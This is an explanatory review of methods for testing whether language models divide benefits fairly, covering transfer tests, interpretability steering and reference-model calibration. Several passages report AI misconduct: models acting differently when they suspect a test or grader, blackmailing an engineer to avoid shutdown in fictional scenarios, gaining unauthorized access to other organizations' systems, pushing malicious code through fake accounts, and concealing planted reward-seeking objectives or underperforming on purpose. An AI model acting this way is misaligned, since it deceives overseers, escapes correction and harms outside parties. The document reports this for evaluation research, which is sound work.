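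The model may have believed its targets were simulated, or it may have believed they were real people and attacked anyway. Its answers to direct questions favor the second explanation, but a model can give one answer when asked and act on a different assumption while it works. Similarly, an evaluator who tells a model that the recipient of a gift is a real person can't be sure the model believes it. Asking the model afterwards whether the recipient was real is a sensible check, but the answer doesn't settle what the model assumed when it chose.

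Models also have good reason to distrust such statements. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which the prompt told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected them to the open internet, and they gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

Good behavior is also hard to interpret when a model may suspect it is being tested. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in these investigations, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the reason is better training or awareness of the test.

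Discarding every run in which the model mentions a test may not be enough, because models don't always write down what affects their choices. Højmark and colleagues cite two of Anthropic's 2026 system cards, which are the company's reports on its models. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, unvoiced reasoning about graders increased over training, and suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behavior. Both findings concern graders in training, so they don't measure how often a model suspects a fairness test without mentioning it.

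A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let w be the share of fair choices when the model suspects a test, u the share when it doesn't, and s the share of "nobody is watching" runs in which it suspects one anyway. The evaluator observes

s·w + (1 − s)·u.

Suppose a model chooses fairly 95% of the time when it suspects it is being observed and 40% of the time when it doesn't, and it suspects observation in 90% of the runs meant to be unobserved. It then chooses fairly in 89.5% of those runs. If the evaluator compares this with 95% in an openly observed condition, removing the judge will seem to lower fairness by 5.5 points, when the real difference is 55. Discarding the runs in which the model voices suspicion helps only a little. If it voices suspicion in 60% of all runs and silently suspects observation in another 30%, it chooses fairly in 81% of the remaining runs, because it still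 suspects observation in three-quarters of them.

A clear drop in fairness is therefore more informative than no drop. But even a drop can mislead, because a model told that nobody is watching may infer that it should behave selfishly. It is safer to leave observers out of the prompt and give the model an ordinary-looking task in which the division is a minor step. Højmark and colleagues also suggest that their method of changing a model's beliefs through training could help measure other dispositions that evaluation awareness would otherwise obscure.

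If evaluators could estimate s from internal measurements, they could solve the equation for u, but the estimate would have to be very accurate. If w is 95% and the observed share is 89.5%, an s of 90% implies that the unsuspecting model chooses fairly 40% of the time, while an s of 80% implies 67.5%.

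## Does trained fairness carry over to unfamiliar cases?

A model that splits money fairly in a game may still assign weekend shifts or office space unfairly when the request doesn't look like an experiment. In a transfer test, an evaluator trains or measures a model on one kind of case, then tests it on cases that involve the same principle but look different. Suppose developers train a model to split money evenly between people with equal claims. If the model learned the principle, it should also spread unpopular shifts evenly, but if it only learned to halve sums of money, it might give all the unpopular shifts to the newest employee. A transfer test goes further than rewording a single game because the model has to work out a new answer.

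### Learning a response or a preference

The same distinction applies to people. In the first experiment of *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning*, 200 people accepted or refused ultimatum offers of 10 to 90 cents out of a dollar. They then responded to offers on behalf of another player, the Teacher, and found out each time whether the Teacher would have accepted. The Teacher usually refused only offers below 50 cents for half of the participants, and usually refused offers above 50 cents as well for the rest. Everyone then responded to offers for themselves again.

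People who had the second Teacher became more likely than the others to refuse offers in their own favor, by about 10 percentage points for offers of 70 cents and 15 for offers of 90 cents. They had learned this while refusing for the Teacher, which cost them nothing, and it carried over to decisions where refusing cost them most of a dollar.

Participants could have memorized the right response to each offer, or they could have worked out how much the Teacher disliked inequality. The researchers compared seven models of the choices people made for the Teacher. The best one continually updated estimates of the Teacher's α and β, the weights on being behind and being ahead in Fehr and Schmidt's formula. It fitted better than models that learned a separate response to each offer, including one that also generalized what it learned to similar offers. This is good evidence about how people learned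 to decide for someone else, but less direct evidence about what changed in their own preferences, because the same five offers appeared in every phase.

Testing learners on offers they got no feedback on would separate the explanations more directly. In the formula, accepting 90 out of 100 has a utility of 90 − 80β, so a responder refuses it if β is above 1.125. Accepting 70 has a utility of 70 − 40β, so a responder refuses it only if β is above 1.75. Someone who learns that the Teacher refuses 70 can infer that the Teacher refuses 90, but not the reverse. A learner who memorizes responses would infer nothing in either direction, and one who relies on similarity would infer about as much in both. An evaluator could train language models on one of these offers and test them on the other.

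### Training on a single game

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained two versions of GPT-4o on different utility functions. The self-interested version learned to maximize its own expected payoff. The moral version learned to maximize

U = (1 − κ)·(own expected payoff) + κ·(own payoff if the other player used the same strategy),

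with κ set to 0.5. The second term is a simple form of Kant's idea that one should act as one would want everyone to act. Each version saw 400 worked examples, all from a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. The examples had different payoffs and included the calculation that led to the best choice. Most were cases where competing theories, such as altruism or inequity aversion, would recommend something else.

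Within that game, the training worked fairly well on payoffs chosen for a human experiment. When the first player had cooperated, the self-interested version never cooperated in return, while the moral version did 89% of the time. But the self-interested version always cooperated when it moved first, even when this was a mistake. In one case, its stated beliefs about the other player implied an expected payoff of 27.5 from cooperating and about 50 from defecting. Lu and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too many cases where cooperating first was the best choice. If so, the model learned a habit of cooperating first from its examples, along with the intended principle.

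The ultimatum game is a stricter test because neither version was trained on it. Proposers chose between an even split of 100 points and an unequal one, and a rejection left both players with 10. Both versions always proposed the even split, but this is not evidence of fairness in the self-interested version, which predicted that responders would accept an 85:15 split only 31% of the time. At that rate, the unequal proposal is worth about 33 points on average, compared with 50 for an even split.

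The responders' choices are more revealing. The table shows how often they accepted unequal offers.

| Offer to the responder | People | GPT-4o before training | Self-interested version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| 30 | 96% | 100% | 96% | 66% |
| 25 | 90% | 100% | 24% | 60% |
| 20 | 88% | 96% | 14% | 26% |
| 15 | 81% | 54% | 0% | 2% |

Neither utility function gives a responder a reason to refuse 15 points and take 10 instead. Yet the self-interested version of the model always refused, and it was far less likely to accept low offers than before its self-interest training. Refusing 25 and accepting 30 implies an α between 0.3 and 0.5 in Fehr and Schmidt's formula, but the training examples assumed an α of zero.

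Lu and colleagues also tested the models on moral dilemmas and pricing, and concluded that the trained preferences carry over. The training did change behavior in both settings, but often not in the direction the utility functions predict. For example, a self-interested passenger should want a self-driving car that always protects its passengers. But in scenarios about riding with a relative or a coworker, the self-interested model rated its willingness to buy such a car below 2 out of 100.

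In the pricing test, two competing firms set prices over 300 rounds. Self-interested firms playing a single round would charge 1.47, while a monopolist would charge 1.93. If both firms used the same strategy, each would earn the most at the monopoly price, so the second term in the moral version's utility should push its price up. Instead, the moral version generally charged less than the self-interested one. Perhaps the training evoked a more general idea of decent behavior that the model had already learned from text, such as not overcharging customers.

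Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained a model on one game, using moral rewards instead of worked examples, and tested it on four others. The version trained with a utilitarian reward, which depends on both players' payoffs, kept cooperating even where this lowered their joint payoff. Swapping the labels of the actions also changed the model's behavior. Both results suggest that the model had partly learned to pick a certain action instead of learning why that action was good.

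An and Du (2025) object in *MoralReason* that these test games were too similar to the training game to prove generalization. This weakens the evidence from the successes but not from the failures, since a model that misapplies a principle in a similar game is unlikely to do better in an unfamiliar one. An and Du trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to reason according to a moral theory, using one set of dilemmas for training and another for testing. Its alignment score rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology, which judges actions by duties.

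These gains are hard to interpret. The score compares how often choices agree with each of three theories and passes the results through a softmax function, which can exaggerate small differences. At the standard setting, the score could never change by more than about 0.42, so An and Du must have used a setting that magnifies differences. The first action was also the deontological choice in 74.7% of the test dilemmas. Unless An and Du shuffled the order, a model that always picked the first action would have agreed with deontology about three-quarters of the time.

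*Pedagogical Games* reports transfer between much less similar tasks. Its training games contained only numbers and no moral language, yet training reduced harmful actions by up to 35% in interactive settings with an unrelated subject. This happened only with repeated public goods games, in which players contribute to a shared pot, and only when the games were about as complex as the model could handle. Games in which two players return each other's favors did not have this effect, possibly because a player can do well in them by learning to repay whoever helped it, without any concern for a group. But a general reluctance to act would also reduce harmful actions, so an evaluator should check that the model still completes its harmless tasks.

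### Training on examples and on reasons

The most detailed comparison of training methods concerns misconduct rather than fairness. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) placed Anthropic's models in fictional situations where they could reach a goal unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved unethically in 22% of cases, averaged over three such tests. The table shows how further training changed this figure.

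| Further training | Unethical behavior on the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar situations in which an assistant behaves well (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar situations in which the assistant also reasons about its values | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind (85 million tokens) | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | About 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewriting step | 19% |

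Training on situations similar to the tests improved test scores but did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of behavior. The model trained on advice did best overall in an older version of those audits, even though the dilemmas in its training data were the users' and it never had to act on them. Similarly, among released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on situations like the tests and almost never resorted to blackmail in them. But in situations far from those it had trained on, it misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training.

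The advice worked because of its content, not just because it was unlike the tests. In the final step, Claude rewrote each answer to agree with Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the advice lowered the rate only from 22% to 19%. Similarly, training on situations that resembled the tests worked much better when the assistant explained its choice.

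Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets against the same three tests, so the lowest figures would probably be somewhat worse on new tests. The separate audits are therefore stronger evidence. The right choice in the three tests was always to refrain from something, so a model that had only become more cautious would also pass. Most of the experiments used Anthropic's small and mid-sized models, and none measured how a model divides benefits.

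A comparable fairness experiment could train one model to answer 50 in dictator games, and another to advise siblings on dividing an inheritance and give reasons. Both models would then have to allocate computing time between research groups with unequal needs.

Training on documents about good behavior has produced mixed results. Kutasov and colleagues reduced one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% with texts about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems. They also found that the benefits of such texts survived later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse only in situations close to those in the documents, and that this effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning. On more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described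 good or bad behavior. The two studies used different models and documents, so their results don't contradict each other, but developers can't assume that the effects of such training will last.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) gives a less optimistic view from within Anthropic, writing that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, where most alternatives to the best datasets did considerably worse. An evaluator can therefore infer little about how a model will behave in a new setting from a developer's report that it received fairness training.

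### From splitting money to dividing goods

When two people have equal claims to $100, splitting it evenly satisfies several ideas of fairness at once. They benefit equally, neither would rather have the other's share, and the worse-off person does as well as possible. When people divide goods instead of money, they may have to choose between these ideas, because people value the same item differently.

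*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* gives an example with two people and three goods, which could be a bicycle, a radio and a lamp. The first person values them at 45, 20 and 35, and the second at 35, 40 and 25. The person dividing the goods may leave some of them unassigned.

| First person gets | Second person gets | Value to each | What the division achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | Bicycle | 35 and 35 | Equitable: both value their own share equally |
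| Bicycle | Radio | 45 and 40 | Envy-free: neither prefers the other's share |
| Bicycle | Radio and lamp | 45 and 65 | The worse-off person does as well as possible |
| Bicycle and lamp | Radio | 80 and 40 | The highest total value |

The last two divisions are also efficient in the economists' sense that nobody could gain without someone else losing. The equitable division is inefficient because it leaves out the radio, and both people would be better off with the envy-free division. A model that rejects equality here may therefore have a good reason.

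The researchers took similar problems with three to six goods from an earlier human experiment and asked four older models for the fairest division, 100 times per problem. People often chose equitable divisions, but the models rarely did so unless the division was also envy-free. One of the models, GPT-4o, had proposed an even split in 96% of Lu and colleagues' ultimatum games before they trained it. Its preference for splitting money equally did not carry over to dividing goods into equally valuable shares.

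However, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently favored equitable divisions when they could choose from a list. This suggests that they had trouble finding such divisions, not that they disliked them. With three people and six goods, any of which may be left out, there are 4,096 possible divisions. Claude often used an easier method, trying to give each person one highly valued item and leaving out the rest if necessary. The list may also have prompted the models to choose equality by making it easier to notice. An evaluator can test for this by listing the divisions but leaving the model to work out how much each person values their share.

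Some problems included money that could make up for an unequal division of goods, but only GPT-4o used it much this way. The difficulty of searching for a fair division does not excuse the inequality the other models left, since adding money to the smaller share takes much less searching than rearranging the goods.

### Equal treatment in hiring

Tests of equal treatment often use short, tidy prompts, and a model that passes them may fail with more realistic ones. Earlier studies had suggested that a simple instruction against bias could remove differences between demographic groups in hiring decisions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added realistic details to the prompts, including company names, descriptions of company culture from public careers pages, and demands such as accepting only the top 10% of candidates.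 With these details, racial and gender differences in interview rates reached 12% despite instructions against bias. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are all now old.

Greater selectivity could explain part of this change even if the underlying bias stayed the same. Suppose a model's scores for equally qualified applicants are 0.3 standard deviations higher on average for one group than for another. If it interviews about half of all applicants, it will interview roughly 56% of one group and 44% of the other, a gap of 12 points. If it interviews about 95%, the rates will be roughly 96% and 93%, a gap of only 3 points. A test in which the model interviews almost everyone can therefore make an instruction against bias look more effective than it is. Evaluators should compare simple and realistic prompts at similar interview rates before concluding that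 the extra detail caused the bias.

Lu and colleagues report that training on the prisoner's dilemma also improved GPT-4o's accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal reliance on stereotypes. The same training made the model better at resisting harmful requests, so a broader change, such as more careful reasoning, is at least as likely an explanation as transfer from games to equal treatment. When the model named a person instead of answering "Unknown", it tended to choose the answer that went against the stereotype, which can also be unequal treatment if nothing in the question supports that answer.

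### A shortcut or a narrow disposition

A model whose fairness doesn't carry over to unfamiliar cases may still have a real disposition to be fair, rather than just following a cue. A judge who treats every defendant alike may still favor her nephew when the family business needs a manager. Her disposition to treat people equally is real, but limited to her work as a judge. Likewise, a model could have a real disposition to divide pay fairly and still assign shifts unfairly.

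To tell a narrow disposition from a shortcut, an evaluator can retest the model on the kind of case where it did well. If its division of pay follows the hours worked and stays the same when names, units and the order of options change, the model has a narrow disposition. If it fails there too, as Tennant and colleagues' model did when they swapped the action labels, the model is more likely to be using a shortcut. Evaluators could check this procedure on models deliberately trained to have one or the other.

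Where a model stops being fair also helps explain why it stops. A model that is fair with money but not with time has a limit on what it cares about. If it is fair when choosing from a list but not when writing its own answer, it more likely has trouble finding a fair answer or is reacting to the format. Before drawing either conclusion, the evaluator should rule out that the model misunderstood the case or applied a different but reasonable standard, such as letting senior staff choose their shifts first.

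Successful transfer can also be misleading, because a habit of giving equal shares can carry over from dividing money to dividing shifts and computing time. The unfamiliar cases should therefore include some with unequal claims. For example, if one of two employees has already worked the last three weekends, splitting the next four evenly would leave that employee with five weekends worked and the other with two.

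## Is there an internal cause of fair choices?

Two models can give the same answers on every test and still arrive at them differently. Researchers with access to a model's parameters can look for this difference by finding internal activity that correlates with fair choices, then changing it to see whether the choices change too.

### Features, patching and steering

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small and now old open model from Meta, has 32. After each layer, the model's state at a given token is a list of 4,096 numbers. A single number rarely means anything by itself, because many concepts share the same numbers.

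A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite this list as a sum of a few items from a very large dictionary. Each item, called a feature, is a fixed direction in the space of possible states, and its activation measures how strongly it is present. Researchers guess what a feature stands for from the texts that activate it or the words it makes more likely.

Suppose a state had only two numbers and the dictionary had three features: "equal shares" (0.6, 0.8), "money" (1, 0) and "refusal" (0, 1). Prompting the model to be generous produces the state (5, 4), which the autoencoder rewrites as 5 × equal shares + 2 × money. Prompting it to be selfish produces (2.6, 1.8), which the autoencoder rewrites as 1 × equal shares + 2 × money + 1 × refusal.

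Activation patching copies a feature's activation from one run into another. Here a researcher would run the selfish prompt but raise "equal shares" from 1 to 5, which changes the state to (5, 5), and let the remaining layers work as usual. If the model then gives more, the change in that feature caused the increase.

Steering adds the same vector to the model's state for every prompt. The difference of 4 in "equal shares" corresponds to the vector (2.4, 3.2). A researcher can add this vector while the model reads a neutral prompt, subtract it to steer in the opposite direction, or scale it up to steer more strongly.

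### Changing gifts in the dictator game

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* applies all three methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers told the model in the system prompt that it was a decision maker, a generous decision maker or a selfish decision maker. The average gift, calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers, was 46.4% of the money with the neutral prompt, 49.1% with "generous" and 22.1% with "selfish".

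To find the features behind this contrast, they subtracted the model's state under "selfish" from its state under "generous" and scored each feature by how far the difference pointed in its direction. They repeated this with eight variations that changed the amount of money, the persona words (such as "prosocial" and "egoistic") or the task description. They kept only features that ranked among the top 1,000 active features in their layer for all nine prompt pairs and always pointed the same way. Of these, they selected the 2,048 with the highest average scores, about 0.024% of all features.

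Next, they sorted these candidates by the other tasks that activated them. They found 328 features that were relatively more active in mathematics and multistep reasoning, and 327 in quick judgments, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. They left the other 1,393 unclassified.

Under the generous prompt, patching the reasoning features to their "selfish" values lowered gifts by 10.3 percentage points. Patching the quick-judgment features the same way lowered gifts by 1.0 point, and patching an equally large random set of unclassified features lowered them by 0.6. Patching in the other direction, under the selfish prompt, gave a similar pattern. So a few hundred features can account for over a third of the 27-point gap between the two personas.

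The random set is a limited control because the researchers drew it from the 2,048 candidates, not from all features. They also matched only the number of features, not how much the patch changed the model's state. If the unclassified features differ less between the two prompts, patching them would have less effect, regardless of what they represent.

To steer the model, the researchers combined all 655 classified features into one vector and used it with the neutral prompt. Adding the vector moved gifts toward an even split, and subtracting it moved them toward zero. In a trust game, an investor sends part of $100 to another player, the amount triples, and the other player may return some of it. Adding the vector also raised the average investment in this game from 16.4% to 43.2%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 2.8%. Contributions to a public good and offers in the ultimatum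 game shifted in the same directions.

A placebo test steered the model on three trick questions with numerical answers, such as the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost $12 together and the bat costs $10 more. The answers barely changed, so the vector does not simply alter every numerical answer. But steering that can change an open choice may not change a correct answer the model is sure of. A stricter placebo test would be to have the model divide $100 between two of its own accounts, where $50 each is still a natural answer but fairness is irrelevant.

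### What the features might represent

The features came from contrasting persona words, so they may encode an instruction about how to behave. This instruction seems to be mainly "be selfish", since 24.3 of the 27 points between the two personas' averages lie between neutral and selfish. All nine prompt pairs also described a dictator game, so the screening could not remove features tied to that game.

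Some features may directly affect the number the model writes without changing how it weighs the players' earnings. When the researchers listed the words each feature promotes most, one feature in layer 23 promoted "split" and "50", and one in layer 28 promoted "zero" and "0". Such a direct effect might also explain why adding the vector raised the smallest offer that ultimatum responders would accept, since either a push toward the answer 50 or a stronger objection to inequality would raise this minimum.

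The researchers' dictator games with multipliers could help separate these explanations. If the recipient gets four times what the dictator gives up, a gift of 20 makes their earnings equal; if the recipient gets a quarter, the gift must be 80. A stronger concern for equal earnings should move gifts closer to 20 in the first game and 80 in the second, whereas general generosity should raise them in both. Adding the vector raised gifts in these games. In the fourfold game, this would make earnings less equal whenever the model was already giving more than 20.

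Even if a feature represents equal shares, it may not produce a model's default choice. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) disguised a dictator game as a currency trade and contrasted prompts for a "rationally optimizing" agent with prompts for a "fair and equitable" one. They then used the difference as a direction for steering four models in the ordinary dictator game. Google's Gemma 3 gave essentially nothing by default, but very strong steering pushed it toward even splits.

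Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, found a similar result in Qwen 2.5-7B, another small model. They built an altruism vector from 50 moral dilemmas about charity, volunteering, helping coworkers and the like. Adding it raised the average dictator gift from $15 to as much as $55. This is better evidence for a general representation than transfer between games with nearly identical prompts. But a dictator who wants equal earnings stops at $50, so the result fits altruism better than fairness. Qwen's state without a persona also looked much like its state under selfish instructions, which suggests that its default choices made little use of the altruism direction.

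A model may also represent something and make little use of it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that changing models' internal beliefs, for example about an opponent's strategy, affected their actions, but that the models underused these beliefs when acting. Similarly, finding a representation of who gets what would not show that it determines how a model divides things.

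### Steering compared with prompting

Ma (2026), in *Computational Basis of Large Language Models’ Decision Making in Social Simulation*, searched the internals of Llama 3.1-8B for the effects of four details in a dictator game: the dictator's gender, the dictator's age, whether the players would meet afterwards, and whether the dictator could only give or could also take. In 1,000 games without steering, the model correctly worked out the final amounts in only 571. In those games, it gave nothing 35% of the time and half 65% of the time. The odds of a gift were 2.9 times as high when the dictator could only give, which resembles List's results with people.

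Inside the model, the direction for this rule lined up almost perfectly with the direction separating gifts of $10 from gifts of nothing. Part of this overlap is by construction, because more of the $10 gifts came from games that allowed only giving.

Ma then tried to change the effect of a female persona, using 1,891 combinations of layer and steering strength. The persona had a statistically significant effect on giving in 320 of them. It increased giving in 315 of these, even when Ma steered away from "female". Steering strength was almost unrelated to the size of the effect.

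Ma concludes that steering can adjust how much a variable matters, but the pattern is close to what chance would produce if steering did nothing. Without steering, the female persona already had a small positive effect that was not statistically significant. If that effect is real, repeating the experiment without steering would give a significant result about one time in five, nearly always positive. With steering, about one in six of Ma's results were significant. There is also reason to expect no effect, because Ma added the same vector to games with male and female personas, which should change giving in general rather than the difference between the personas.

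Fan and colleagues directly compared prompting with steering in the larger Llama-3.3-70B, which played the responder in the ultimatum game. By default, the model began accepting offers at about 30 out of 100. With an altruistic persona in the prompt, it accepted offers as low as 10. In a gambling task, steering had the advantage of changing the model's attitude to risk more gradually, but good prompts were competitive with steering in the ultimatum game. If a few sentences in a prompt can change a choice about as well as steering can, then the success of steering is little evidence of what causes the default choice.

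The list of features active without any intervention is more informative. The top three concerned payoffs in social situations, game theory, and the language of offers and counteroffers. A feature for descriptions of research experiments also made the top ten, but the altruism feature used for steering did not. This is more consistent with the model recognizing an experiment than with altruism. It isn't strong evidence, though, because the prompt called the task an experiment, and an active feature may have no effect on the choice.

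The label "altruism" also covers different tendencies. Fan and colleagues count accepting a low offer as altruistic, but the generosity vector in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* made responders demand more. A responder might accept less out of kindness toward the proposer, or demand more because it objects to inequality. Fan and colleagues also steered the model with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict acceptance from the model's state. Since the model accepts large offers more often than small ones, the probe could do well just by detecting the size of the offer.

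### Removing features under a neutral prompt

To find out whether features produce the default choice, researchers would have to remove them while the model reads a neutral prompt. They could set each activation to zero, or to its average on unrelated text, and see whether the gift changes. They should also run this test in a disguised game, such as two neighbors dividing 85 liters of lamp oil. The table shows what to expect if the model splits evenly in every version before the features are removed.

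| What the features do | Standard game, $100 | Standard game, $70 | Disguised game, 85 liters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh how benefits are divided | Less equal | Less equal | Less equal |
| Carry out a persona instruction | No change | No change | No change |
| Recognize the famous game | Changes | Changes | No change |
| Promote the answer "50" | Changes | No change | No change |

A habit of halving everything would produce the same results as a concern for how the money is divided, so researchers should include the case where the recipient already has $40. If the features serve only that habit, removing them should not change a gift of $30.

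Removing hundreds of features may also damage the model. Researchers would need to remove other features that change its state by the same amount, for comparison, and check that the model can still work out what each player gets. An unchanged gift would be weaker evidence than a changed one, because other features may carry the same information as the removed ones.

### Written reasons as evidence

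A model's own explanation is easier to obtain than its internal states. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can affect the answer because the model uses its earlier words as input. Others justify the answer afterwards, and that justification may be accurate but can't have caused the answer. Neither is necessary for a near-even split, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave 46.4% on average when it could write only a number.

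A model's written reasons can help show when it is recalling published research. In Cook and colleagues' version of the dictator game, the recipient may refuse an offer, but the dictator then keeps everything, so a selfish dictator has no reason to fear refusal. Microsoft's Phi 4 nevertheless justified offering 40% partly by saying that people commonly accept offers of 40% to 50%. This is true of the ultimatum game, so the model had probably recalled results from the wrong experiment. Other explanations also cited research on such games.

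A model's stated concern for fairness is weaker evidence, since post-training may reward explanations that sound considerate. Cook and colleagues also had models answer as 60 fictional people with different jobs, ages and hometowns. Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant, offered 45% and attributed this to an experienced accountant's sense of fairness and balance. But in six of the seven models they analyzed, the choice of person explained less than 6% of the variation in offers; the exception was Gemma 3, at about 65%. If a model would have made much the same offer when playing a secretary, the accountant's values are probably not the reason for it.

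A model's stated reasons and its choices can move in opposite directions. Sun and Zhang steered Qwen toward forgiveness in trust games where the other player had previously betrayed it. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated the steered answers as more forgiving because they talked about rebuilding confidence, but Qwen sent less money than it did without steering. Someone who read only the explanations could get the direction of the change wrong. Strong steering can make a model incoherent, so the result doesn't show how often reasons and choices diverge in normal use.

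An evaluator can test whether a model uses its stated reason by editing that reason. Suppose a model writes that the recipient already has $40 and is about to conclude that it should give $30 out of $100. The evaluator changes the $40 to $20 in both the prompt and the reasoning, deletes any later calculations, and lets the model continue. A model that uses the reason should now give $40. If it still gives $30, it probably chose that amount for some other reason. Editing only the reasoning would be a stricter test of whether the written reasoning affects the choice, but the model might notice the contradiction and correct it.

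### Suppressing the representation of a test

Researchers can also intervene on a suspected cue rather than on the fair choice. Anthropic did this when it changed Claude Fable 5's behavior by suppressing the model's representation of its grader. To test fairness, researchers could measure the difference between the model's internal states on obvious tests and on ordinary requests, then subtract it while the model divides computing time between two research groups. If the model then split the time evenly less often, its suspicion of a test may have been supporting the even splits. But obvious tests also tend to be tidier and more formal than ordinary requests, so the subtraction might remove more than the suspicion. Subtracting a random vector of the same size would show whether any disturbance has this effect. Rewriting the obvious tests in the style of ordinary requests, while still stating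 that they are tests, would help separate the suspicion from the style.

If the model kept splitting evenly, the researchers would still have to show that the suppression had worked. They could try it on a model they had trained to be fair only when it recognizes a test. If that model also kept splitting evenly, the suppression would have failed to remove the cue.

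## How to combine the controls in one evaluation

Each control rules out only some explanations. A disguised game can expose recall, for example, but a model disposed to please graders may pass it as easily as a fair one. An evaluator therefore needs several controls and a way to interpret their results together. The four steps below use a running example in which a lottery gives the model 20 points, and the model can accept them or cancel everyone's points.

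### Step one: write down the predictions

The example has three basic stories. In the first, the other player also gets 20 points. In the second, the other player gets 20 and a prize of 80 goes back to the organizers. In the third, the other player gets the 80. The evaluator runs each story with and without an extra 10-point penalty for rejecting, and with and without a sentence saying that a reviewer will score the answer for fairness, which makes 12 conditions.

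Before collecting answers, the evaluator writes down what each rival explanation predicts about rejections. Cue-following here means preferring equal outcomes only when the prompt contains a cue, such as the word "players".

| Change to the story | Fairness disposition | Reaction to the larger sum | Cue-following | Reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prize of 80 appears, but nobody gets it | No change | More | No change | No change |
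| The other player gets the 80 | More | No further change | More only where the cue appears | More only if a reviewer is mentioned |
| Rejecting costs 10 extra points | Perhaps fewer, but still more when the other player gets 80 | No firm prediction | No firm prediction | No firm prediction |
| A reviewer will score the answer | No change | No change | No change | More when the other player gets 80 |

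The charge for rejecting does little to separate the explanations. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a responder who starts with the same amount as the other player rejects the 20:80 split if α exceeds 1/3 without the charge and 0.6 with it, so the charge may make even a fair model reject less often. But without it, the evaluator can't claim that the model still acts fairly when it has to pay to do so.

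Research on ape language in the 1960s and 1970s went wrong partly because, according to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), the researchers relied on anecdotes and had no meaningful baselines or control conditions. They lost their funding after Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee named Nim and its trainers, analyzed the signs statistically and published negative results. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) recommends that AI researchers scrutinize alternative explanations, as animal cognition researchers do, to avoid both overrating and underrating a system.

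Picking favorable results is more tempting with language models because trying another prompt takes almost no effort. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a re-evaluation of studies that used models to label data. Changing the model or the prompt led to wrong conclusions for 31% of hypotheses, and someone who chose the setup dishonestly could have reversed the direction of 68% of the significant effects.

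Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends naming one or a few main comparisons in advance, treating the rest as exploratory, and disclosing even the prompts researchers tried and abandoned. In the example, the main comparison uses the two stories that mention 80 points, with no charge and no reviewer. The evaluator also sets in advance the smallest difference that would matter, say 15 percentage points.

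### Step two: calibrate the test on reference models

A reference model has a known disposition because someone trained it to have one. The evaluator needs at least three kinds:

- A model that has learned a principle of fair division from varied cases, such as wages, chores and water, some of them with unequal claims.
- A model that chooses the equal outcome whenever a certain cue appears and otherwise takes as much as it can.
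- A model that does whatever a stated grader rewards, whether that is equality or the largest total.

All of these models take the full test, on stories that were not in their training data. If their answers don't differ as predicted in the table, the test isn't ready to use on an unknown model.

A test that looks sensible can fail this check. Højmark and colleagues first tried to measure reward-seeking by training a model on documents describing one party's preferences and checking whether the model's code changed. In their reference models, the code changed by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. For example, the model trained to please leadership learned that a certain coding style was favored under EU law, inferred that leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style. Without reference models, the researchers might have published this measure. They replaced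 it with the one based on conflicting preferences.

A calibration can also fail because the reference model lacks the intended disposition. Højmark and colleagues gave this explanation when the improved measure did poorly on the version trained to please users. The original model had already tended to favor the grader, and separate checks showed that this version had learned its role least well. The explanation is plausible, but an evaluator could excuse any failed calibration in the same way. The evaluator should therefore confirm that each reference model has the intended disposition before running the calibration, and drop those that don't.

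Researchers have also planted objectives in models to test whether auditors can find them. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from the programs that grade answers in training, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. In a later auditing game by Taylor and colleagues, auditors could not identify deliberately underperforming models from their answers alone.

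AuditBench consists of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An automated auditor questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations when the auditor used only ordinary conversation. The best additional tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

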